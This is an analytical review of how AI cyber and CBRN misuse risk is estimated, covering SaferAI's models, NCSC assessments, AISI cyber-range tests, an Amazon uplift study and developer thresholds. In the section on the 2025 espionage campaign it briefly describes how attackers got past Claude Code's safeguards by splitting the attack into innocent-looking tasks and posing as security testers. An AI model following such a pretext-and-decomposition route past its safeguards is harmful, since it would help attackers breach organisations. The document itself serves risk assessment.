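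They also compared a simulated panel with human panels. In one comparison, the simulated panel's estimates differed from a human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. A gap smaller than 16.6 points is easy to achieve, since an estimate exactly halfway between the two human panels would differ from each by only 8.3. Agreement with one panel is also weak evidence of accuracy when another panel disagrees with that panel so strongly.

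Language models are attractive mainly because they can simulate a panel of experts in minutes instead of months. Researchers can change one piece of evidence and rerun the panel as often as they like. This can show which assumptions affect the answer most, even if the answer itself is unreliable.

### Whether small questions are better than one large one

SaferAI splits each risk into parts because few people could say how much harm AI-assisted ransomware will do next year, but many specialists have a view on how often a gang gets past a firm's first defences. Splitting also shows where people disagree. The experts differed over whether criminal organisations would accept new gangs, and they might never have discovered this if they had argued only about the total.

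Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If all four estimates are twice the true value, the product is 16 times too high. Errors in estimates about AI are probably related, because people who put a lot of weight on benchmark scores, as Group A did, tend to give high estimates for every factor.

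Splitting an attack into steps can also make it seem harder than it is. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each step against the half of firms that are poorly defended and a 30% chance against the half that are well defended. The average chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying 60% by itself for five steps gives about 8%. The true success rate is about 30%, because nearly all the successful attacks are on poorly defended firms.

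To avoid this mistake, SaferAI asks experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has succeeded. The experts then have to remember that an attack that has got that far is probably against a weak defender. This is difficult to do 50 times in a row, especially as some steps happen several times in a single attack and SaferAI asks for one probability that covers all the repetitions.

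Splitting an estimate into parts is safest when observed data can reveal an error in the total, as records of ransom payments did for the estimate without AI. No such data exist for the estimates with AI. More parts also mean more questions, which is why SaferAI got human estimates for only one of nine scenarios.

### When models outgrow the tests

SaferAI's risk models use benchmark scores to estimate harm, so they depend on up-to-date scores. The best AI models solved about 20% of the Cybench exercises in February 2025 and about 55% by October, when SaferAI ran its final simulations. For BountyBench, SaferAI had to use the results from the benchmark's original paper because nobody had updated the public rankings. The "best AI" in the study was therefore already out of date in some respects, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

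Even a current score does not fit neatly with the method's assumption that a model able to solve one task can solve every easier one. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113, which was the first 14. SaferAI therefore treated the system as if it had solved only the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved some of the hardest and failed many of the easy ones.

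Once a model can solve the hardest tasks, the method gives the same estimate for it and for every better model. In the ransomware example, the last column of the table would then show only the minimum harm, and the actual harm could be higher by an unknown amount.

The experts made their estimates for that level before any model had reached it, and those estimates had the widest ranges. As with the virology test, the experts may have imagined a more capable AI than the first one to reach that level.

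SaferAI could switch to harder benchmarks, but it would then need new estimates for the new tasks. For its one scenario with human experts, it would have to find another panel willing to answer 50 questions twice.

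## The British government's judgements on AI and cyber attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published assessments of AI and cyber attacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Its analysts express their estimates in set phrases such as "highly likely", whereas SaferAI turned its estimates into sums of money. The analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as academic research, public sources and information from industry. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 assessment, said the government was declassifying it.

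Another government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), measures AI models' capability by running them through simulated attacks. The NCSC judges what attackers will do with that capability.

### A 30% chance counts as "unlikely"

British intelligence analysts take their phrases from a scale called the probability yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate ranges:

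| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts avoid exact numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But the phrases can mislead readers who don't have the yardstick. A company may ignore a kind of attack described as "unlikely", but would probably prepare for it if told the chance was 30%.

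The yardstick is also too coarse for rare catastrophes. The biosecurity experts' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% for a human-caused epidemic would both be a "remote chance", so a fivefold rise in risk would not change the phrase. Officials also cannot multiply a phrase by a number of deaths or a sum of money. They therefore use percentages when they compare national risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, they combine attackers' intent, attackers' capability and the targets' vulnerability into one percentage for the likelihood of a "reasonable worst-case scenario".

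Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from how likely they think it is. Two judgements can both be "likely" even if one rests on many good sources and the other on a single old report. The second is more liable to change. The NCSC did not attach confidence ratings to its public judgements in 2024 or 2025, so readers could not tell which ones rested on weaker evidence.

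### Three kinds of attacker, five stages of attack

In its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC graded how much AI would help attackers over the next two years with tasks including lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the same network) and exfiltration (copying data out).

| Stage | Leading states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Less skilled hackers and criminals |
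|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

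The NCSC's grades are easy to misread because plain "uplift" is larger than "moderate uplift". The cell on leading states making malware gives the probability that AI would help, while the other cells give the size of the help, so it is unclear how much AI would help those states if it helped at all. None of the grades has a unit, such as hours saved or extra victims.

The table also seems to conflict with the text of the assessment. In the text, the NCSC judged that any uplift in making malware would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable, but in the table novices gain more from AI at this stage than organised criminals do. The phrase "from a low base" may explain the difference, since someone who can barely write a program can improve a great deal and still be no danger to a well-defended company.

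The grading does make one useful distinction, between getting into a network and moving around inside it. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help almost anyone write convincing emails, but to give little help once attackers were inside a network, where they would still rely on human expertise. AISI's later tests show that the second expectation has held up poorly.

### Checking the earlier forecasts

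The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. It first made this judgement for the period to 2025, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* extended it by two years. Consistent with this, Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used known software flaws, stolen credentials or deception. This does not show how often AI was involved, because a deceptive email counts as deception whether or not AI wrote it.

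The NCSC also thought in 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. Its annual reviews counted 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 in the following year and 80 in the year to August 2026. The count rose and then fell while AI models kept improving, so it isn't evidence of a steady rise in attacks. It doesn't rule one out either, because it excludes small attacks and unreported ones. The NCSC had written that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons.

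Some of the judgements could hardly turn out to be wrong. Five of the six key judgements from 2025 use the words "almost certainly", and one of those five is that AI will make "elements" of cyber attacks more effective. The NCSC also reasonably warned that "technical surprise is likely", but it did not say which of its other judgements a surprise would overturn.

The NCSC's boldest forecast was that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely "to 2027", and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" still meant a 25% to 35% chance. If such an attack happened, the forecast probability would have been too low, but one outcome could not show that the NCSC's analysts were badly calibrated.

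The newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. According to Constantin, the NCSC now thinks it highly likely that by then someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power or water. It also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations.

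These phrases change when other people repeat them. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, describes the ransomware attack as "likely" instead of "highly likely", which lowers its probability on the yardstick from 80–90% to 55–75%. According to the same summary, states "will be able to" use AI in their operations, which is a much weaker claim than that they will use it routinely.

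### A 20-hour attack with 32 steps

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, as Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

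With ten attempts each, the gap between three successes and six could easily be chance. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved. Long attacks can exaggerate small differences between models. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need to get each step right about 96% of the time to finish three runs in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six. At 90% per step it would finish only one run in thirty, so a model can look harmless on such a test until shortly before it starts to complete it.

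The results contradict the NCSC's 2024 expectation that AI would be of little use inside a network. But both ranges were small networks with no active defence, and the models began with access that a real attacker would first have to gain, so the results don't show that the same models could get past a working security team.

### From eight months to 4.7

AISI uses a larger set of shorter tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

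In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate the horizon grows 2.8 times in a year, and at the second nearly six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the human times for the others, so its measurement depends partly on the same kind of judgement as the surveys. If every estimate were twice the true time, the doubling rate would not change, because all the horizons would be too long by the same proportion. But the rate would be wrong if the errors grew with the length of the task. Suppose the true horizon rises from one hour to four in a year, which is one doubling every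 six months. If experts estimate that the four-hour tasks take eight hours, the horizon will seem to have doubled every four months.

This matters because the longest tasks have the fewest human timings. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five, so AISI cannot tell from these tasks how much more either model could do. AISI also limits the text a model can process to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, so the published horizons understate what the models can do.

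Two checks support the general finding of rapid growth. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. METR's results for software, which come from different models and tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI has since built harder ranges. In December 2026 it published results for "Zero Energy", a simulated research company whose security design the NCSC helped review. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers had not planted a route for attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

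GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Given only an objective, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

An assessor who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that AI could not yet break into a network of this kind. The NCSC's assessments come a year or more apart, and in that time AI can go from never breaking into such a network to always succeeding.

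AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's main protections, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond and, unusually, no cloud services. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

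Zero Energy is therefore stronger evidence than the earlier ranges against the forecast that skilled people would have to stay involved. It shows that skilled people are no longer always needed for the technical work. No one has yet tested whether a model could do the same while a security team was trying to stop it.

### How many attackers, and what defenders do

Expected harm also depends on how many people attack, and neither the NCSC nor AISI estimates that. In 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would reach a wider range of attackers, but it gave no figure. AISI's tests involve no human attackers, and on Zero Energy it did not measure how much the models would help one.

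The computing costs suggest that money will not be the main limit. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, a gang makes 200 attempts a year. At $168 each, 200 runs would cost about $34,000, or 6% of the average ransom SaferAI assumed. A gang would still need a capable model without working safeguards, a way to collect the ransom and a willingness to risk arrest. Models that anyone can download may meet the first of these needs. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers already adapt and retrain such models instead of building their own.

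Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws and repair them first. Mythos Preview reportedly helped to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser (Wired-Gov, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, 2026), though nobody has disclosed how serious they were. The British government's own scheme, Project DROMOS, found hundreds of possible flaws in government software during its pilot. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that such flaws would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, 2026).

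Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thinks the long-term effect could be good if software suppliers use these tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. But a repair protects only those who install it. Attackers can also use it to learn where to look in systems that nobody has updated, and by 2025 they were often exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure.

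The NCSC therefore expected a "digital divide" between organisations that keep up and a large number that do not, and techUK reports that it now sees the gap widening. Suppose one attack in ten succeeds today, and AI halves that rate against organisations that use it well and doubles it against the others. If half of all organisations use it well, the average success rate rises to 12.5%, and if three quarters do, it falls to 8.75%. Attackers who can pick out the weak organisations would succeed 20% of the time in either case. To forecast the total harm, we would need to know how quickly ordinary companies will improve, which AISI's tests cannot show.

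### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real incidents could fill some of these gaps. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes how hackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The hackers got round the safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm running tests.

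The NCSC's analysts treat a report like this as information from industry and weigh it against any intelligence they have on the same group. This report fits the NCSC's forecast of six months earlier, because skilled attackers automated parts of their work, used familiar methods and stayed in charge.

The figure of 80% to 90% is harder to interpret. If it refers to working time, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. If it refers to separate actions, the gain could be small, because people may still have done everything difficult. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Estimating uplift would also require knowing how many of the thirty organisations the hackers would have broken into without AI, and nobody knows that.

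Outsiders could not check much of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other security firms could have looked for in their own records. It had good reasons to keep some of this secret, such as protecting its customers and the victims. But only Anthropic had the conversations with Claude, and it had competing interests, because publishing the report meant admitting embarrassing misuse but also promoted Claude's abilities and Anthropic's monitoring.

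A developer also sees only what happens on its own service, so it would miss the same group's use of a downloaded model. The number of cases that developers report is therefore a minimum, and it depends partly on how hard each developer looks.

### Secret evidence and public reasoning

An intelligence agency may be able to confirm such a case by watching the hackers. It can also learn about intent, which can't be learned by testing a model. Constantin reports that the NCSC judges it highly likely that China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure. When Righetti estimated how many people would attempt a biological attack, he had only public cases to work from, and his sources differed by a factor of thousands. Classified evidence could be more useful for such questions than any amount of public argument.

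Readers cannot tell which judgements have such evidence behind them. The standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office responsible for the yardstick, require analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. The NCSC's public assessments state some assumptions, but they rarely show what supports a particular judgement. The 2024 assessment, for example, assumed no major breakthrough in AI. The assessments also express each judgement in one agreed phrase, whereas a survey would show how much the experts disagreed. An agency that will be blamed for any attack it fails to foresee also has a reason to err on the side of warning.

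AISI's work is easier to criticise because it publishes its success rates, the limits it set on the models and the weaknesses in its figures for how long people take. Other researchers can argue that a task was too easy or a network unrealistic, but they can't repeat most of the tests because developers seldom give outsiders a model with its safeguards switched off.

Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk within months. These five countries share intelligence, so their joint statement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

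## One study design applied to four kinds of weapon

Most research on how AI helps people plan CBRN attacks concerns biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares its study with ten earlier ones, nine of which were mainly or entirely about biological weapons.

Results for different weapons are also hard to compare because different teams produce them using different methods. When Amazon tested its first Nova models, the consulting firm Deloitte examined biology and a group at Carnegie Mellon University examined chemistry, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). Nemesys Insights, a firm that runs such tests for technology companies, examined radiological and nuclear weapons with eight specialists. For a later model, described in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova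 Premier* (2025), Nemesys wrote 120 prompts about biology and had three specialists score the answers. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that specialists thought it should definitely have refused. This showed what the model would reveal, but not whether a novice could have found the same information online.

In July 2026 Amazon and Nemesys published a study that used one method for all four kinds of weapon. Novices wrote attack plans with and without an AI model, and specialists graded the plans. The study reported material uplift only for radiological weapons, which expose people to harmful radiation without a nuclear explosion.

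### Making a plan and improving one

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part. They placed each participant in one of three groups and tried to balance the groups' experience with LLMs. The group sizes they published add up to 531, and they do not explain the difference.

| Domain | No model, then model | No model only | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 |
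| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 |

Participants received a fictional attacker's profile, a target and a budget, and had six hours to write a plan. People without the model could use an ordinary search engine. The first group came back on a second day and spent four hours revising their plans with the model.

This design separates two effects. Generative uplift is the model's help in making a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues measured it by comparing the model-only group's plans with all the first-day plans made without the model. Revisionist uplift is the model's help in improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the first group's revised plans with its original ones.

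Comparing people with themselves removes differences in talent. But people spent four more hours on the revised plans, and no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could come from the extra time. It is also unclear whether people using the model could search the internet. If they could not, the study may understate what AI adds for a real attacker, who would have both.

The study does not name the model, but it was probably Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, describe an uplift study of that model by Nemesys that also found a gain only in the radiological domain, but they report nearly 800 participants, which does not match the number in this study. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly below Nova Premier's 30%, so a stronger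 model might have helped more with biology. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that Amazon was retiring most of the Nova family.

### Grading without knowing who had the model

Technical and operational specialists graded the plans. Most of the technical specialists had or were nearly finished with a doctorate in the relevant science. The operational specialists knew how terrorists and criminals work, either from research or from careers in the military, intelligence or the police. Gupta and colleagues count 46 technical and 32 operational specialists but 67 people overall, probably because 11 people judged both radiological and nuclear plans and were counted twice.

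For each step of a plan, such as getting materials or carrying out the attack, technical specialists rated accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated the probability of success. Operational specialists estimated the probability that the attacker would manage the non-scientific part of the step and that the authorities would stop the plot at that step. Both groups judged each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. They then estimated how likely the whole plan was to deliver the weapon and, except in the nuclear domain, to cause mass casualties, defined as at least 100.

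At least two specialists of each kind graded every plan, and another also graded it if two scores were too far apart. The graders were not told whether the author had used the model. Staff removed phrases that would have revealed this, but some graders may still have recognised an AI model's writing style.

### Expert-level instructions and no material uplift

The technical specialists also judged whether the instruction in each AI-assisted plan was as good as an expert's. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the ranges below are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of plans.

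| Domain | AI-assisted plans | Rated expert level or better | Approximate range | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 59% to 78% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 12% to 28% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 57% to 77% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 18% to 36% | No |

Chemical and radiological plans did almost equally well on this measure, yet the study found material uplift only for the radiological ones. This is possible because the expert rating measures the model's capability, not its uplift. If novices can find equally good chemical information with a search engine, a model that explains chemistry like a professor adds little. Amazon likewise defines its CBRN threshold as material uplift beyond what public research and existing tools provide.

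The expert rating was also an easy test to pass, since only 10% of the plans had to reach expert level. Another test was even easier. It counted a conversation with the model as scientific instruction if one answer contained both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram", so a bread recipe could qualify. In every domain, at least 96% of the AI-assisted plans involved a conversation that met this test.

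The test for material uplift was much stricter. On at least one score, the gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for making a plan and for improving one. In the text of their results, Gupta and colleagues report a significant radiological gain only for making a plan, and only on the technical scores, which alone would not meet their test. They still mark the radiological domain as having met it, but elsewhere describe the domain as "slightly above" the threshold.

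Chemical plans scored higher on some operational measures after people revised them with the model, but the gain was below the threshold and could be due to the extra four hours. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions, so the model seems to have helped with one task and hindered the other.

### Two hundred comparisons and small groups

With several scores for each step and two effects to test, the study involved about 50 comparisons in each domain, or roughly 200 in all. Even if the model had no effect, about ten would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, a difference is significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.1% of the time.

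This makes false alarms unlikely but real effects easy to miss. Suppose the model improves the accuracy of biological plans by one point out of ten, enough to count as material, and scores typically vary by two points from plan to plan. With 49 plans made with the model and 90 made without it, the test would detect the improvement only about three times in ten. It would also have to detect a gain in the revised plans. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no biological, chemical or nuclear uplift.

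The radiological result, by contrast, probably overstates the true gain. Only 35 people made a radiological plan with the model from the start, fewer than in any other group. When groups are small and the test is strict, a measured effect usually has to be large to pass. Repeating the radiological part with a few hundred people would give a more reliable estimate.

### Thresholds from past plots

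Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the AI-assisted plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. They took their thresholds for the chemical, biological and radiological domains from a database of past plots by people and groups outside governments. In 214 of 387 chemical plots (55%), the attackers used a chemical, and 11 of the plots (3%) caused at least 100 casualties.

No biological or radiological plot had caused that many, so they counted smaller attacks in those domains. The 4% threshold for biology comes from four plots with at least ten casualties, and the 2% threshold for radiological weapons comes from a single plot with 50 casualties. For the nuclear domain, they used a separate dataset of 23 known thefts or illegal transfers of material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 cases, which implies a success rate of 17%.

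The table compares these thresholds with the specialists' average estimates for the AI-assisted plans. Where the technical and operational specialists disagreed, the study used the lower average.

| Domain | Threshold for delivery | Estimate for plans | Threshold for mass casualties | Estimate for plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
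| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 17% | 8% | none | none |

Only the radiological plans passed both tests, but that result depends heavily on the thresholds, which differed between domains. For delivery, the plans in all four domains would have reached the radiological threshold of 7%, and none would have reached the chemical threshold of 55%. A low threshold means that past attackers usually failed. It makes sense to ask whether people with AI would do better than those attackers, but the answer does not show which weapon is the most dangerous.

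The radiological threshold for delivery is based on only three successes in 42 plots, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The 23% estimate is above that range, so the small number of plots does not by itself explain the result.

It matters more that many of the plots in the database were never meant to hurt 100 people, because small attacks are easier to carry out. The 55% threshold is therefore probably too high for chemical plans that aim at mass casualties. The tests also leave out the plans that people wrote without the model. If those plans would have passed too, passing is not evidence of uplift.

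### Probabilities that nobody can check

The technical specialists' estimates seem hard to reconcile with the record of past attacks. They gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same 11% chance of causing mass casualties. Taken literally, this means that almost every attack that went ahead would harm at least 100 people. Only 11 of the 214 chemical attacks in the database (5%) harmed that many. For the radiological plans the estimates were 23% and 21%, although none of the three past radiological attacks harmed 100 people.

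Past attackers may have had smaller aims, or the specialists may have been overconfident. The specialists may also have answered the question about casualties as if the weapon had already been delivered, since they had just judged each step of the plan that way. If so, the two estimates should be multiplied, which would put the chance of mass casualties at about 1% for the chemical plans, below the threshold, and about 5% for the radiological plans, still above it.

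The two kinds of specialist also disagreed. Technical specialists gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operational specialists gave them 19.6%. Operational specialists may have assumed that the science would work because judging it was not their job. Using the lower figure is a reasonable way to handle the disagreement, but it determines the result, because 2.6% is below the 4% threshold while the average of the two figures, about 11%, is well above it.

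Nobody can ethically test these probabilities by carrying out the plans, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. But the Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt the probabilities, because the virologists overestimated the novices' success by more than any other group of forecasters. The specialists who graded the attack plans had backgrounds similar to the virologists' and could see only what the novices had written.

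### One method but four different tests

Using one method makes some comparisons fairer. The three groups, the scales and the rule for material uplift were the same in each domain, and the same pool of operational specialists graded all the plans. A difference between two domains is therefore less likely to come from the study design than it would be if the results came from two unrelated studies.

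The participants differed between weapon types, however. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, a novice was someone who had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. For nuclear weapons, participants needed no scientific training and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. This difference may partly explain the lack of uplift for nuclear weapons.

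Gupta and colleagues left out complete beginners because they could not act on the model's advice. They also left out people with more training, arguing that they can already plan an attack and would inflate the measured uplift. But including skilled people would lower the average if they gain little from AI, and leaving them out hides a serious risk if they gain a lot. The choice still matches developers' policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that developers are converging on help to non-experts as the threshold for biological risk.

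The tasks differed as well. Nuclear participants had a budget of $75,000 and planned to acquire and smuggle material, but not to build a weapon with it. The others had $7,500 and planned an attack at a public event. The definition of the 100 casualties also varied. In the biological scenario they were serious infections, while in the radiological one exposure to dangerous radiation was enough, which may be easier to achieve.

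Different technical specialists judged the chemical, biological and radiological plans. They gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon, the biological plans 7% and the radiological plans 23%. The operational specialists, who worked across the domains, gave similar estimates for all three, at 23%, 25% and 25%. So radiological weapons stand out only in the estimates of one technical panel. That panel probably didn't just give high estimates in general, because largely the same people gave the nuclear plans only 8%, although for a different task.

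Equal uplift would not mean equal risk. The study counts any attack with at least 100 casualties as a success, however many more people it harms. A contagious virus could kill millions, while a chemical or radiological attack harms mainly the people near it. The study was too small to rule out a slight biological uplift, and even that could matter more than a large radiological one.

### Amazon tested its own model

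Seven of the eleven authors worked at Amazon when they did the research, and the other four are from Nemesys. Krishna and colleagues call the Nemesys study independent, but Amazon had an interest in a low result and helped write the rules. Those rules required a gain in both comparisons and used the lower of the two specialists' averages. Both choices make it harder for a model to exceed a threshold. Gupta and colleagues say they set the criteria before collecting the data, but outsiders could confirm this only from a dated public plan like the one Active Site registered.

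But Amazon published an unwelcome result, which makes it less likely that it designed the study to find nothing. It then trained the model on examples related to the radiological finding and strengthened its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest, but they give no figures. A retest with groups as small as the first test's could also miss a remaining gain.

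Amazon cannot rely on content filters for its newer model, Ergo, which customers can download and modify, as Amazon (2026) announced in December.

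## How AI developers decide that a model is dangerous in one domain and not in another

Amazon judged its model against thresholds it had written itself, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do. The companies publish much of their reasoning in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A system card is a kind of expert assessment that contains test scores, the results of uplift trials, the opinions of outside specialists and the company's conclusion. Staff weigh the evidence without a set formula, and executives decide.

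### Abilities and outcomes

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Developer and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
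| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe (ability) | No threshold |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Does the work of the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon (ability) | No threshold |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat (ability) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits important flaws (ability) |
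| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people (ability) | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal (ability) |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" (outcome) | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" (outcome) |

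In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) distinguish cyber thresholds based on what a model can do from those based on how much harm it adds. They point out that a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold concerns abilities, and a model that can automate attacks has that ability even if only a few vetted customers can use it. To decide whether the model adds severe harm, Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how many criminals would get hold of it and what they would have achieved without it.

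The Frontier Model Forum classifies the same Google DeepMind threshold as a capability threshold, so people who study these policies disagree about which type it is. The Forum notes that capabilities are easier to measure than risk, which helps explain why most companies chose capability thresholds.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds for its tests, below the levels in its policy. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the level in the policy. An alert lets the company start preparing before it has to decide whether a model is dangerous.

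### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include better security against theft of the model and classifiers that block dangerous conversations. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had done so. It had ruled this out for every earlier model.

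Part of the evidence was an uplift trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Outside specialists who had tried to get dangerous help from the model also reported that it differed in kind from earlier models.

A single missing step can ruin a plan, so a plan that scores two and a half times as high is not two and a half times as likely to work. Active Site's laboratory trial later found that the leading models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear benefit. The scores would probably not have been enough if Anthropic had needed to show that Opus 4 was dangerous, but they made it hard to defend a confident claim that the model was safe.

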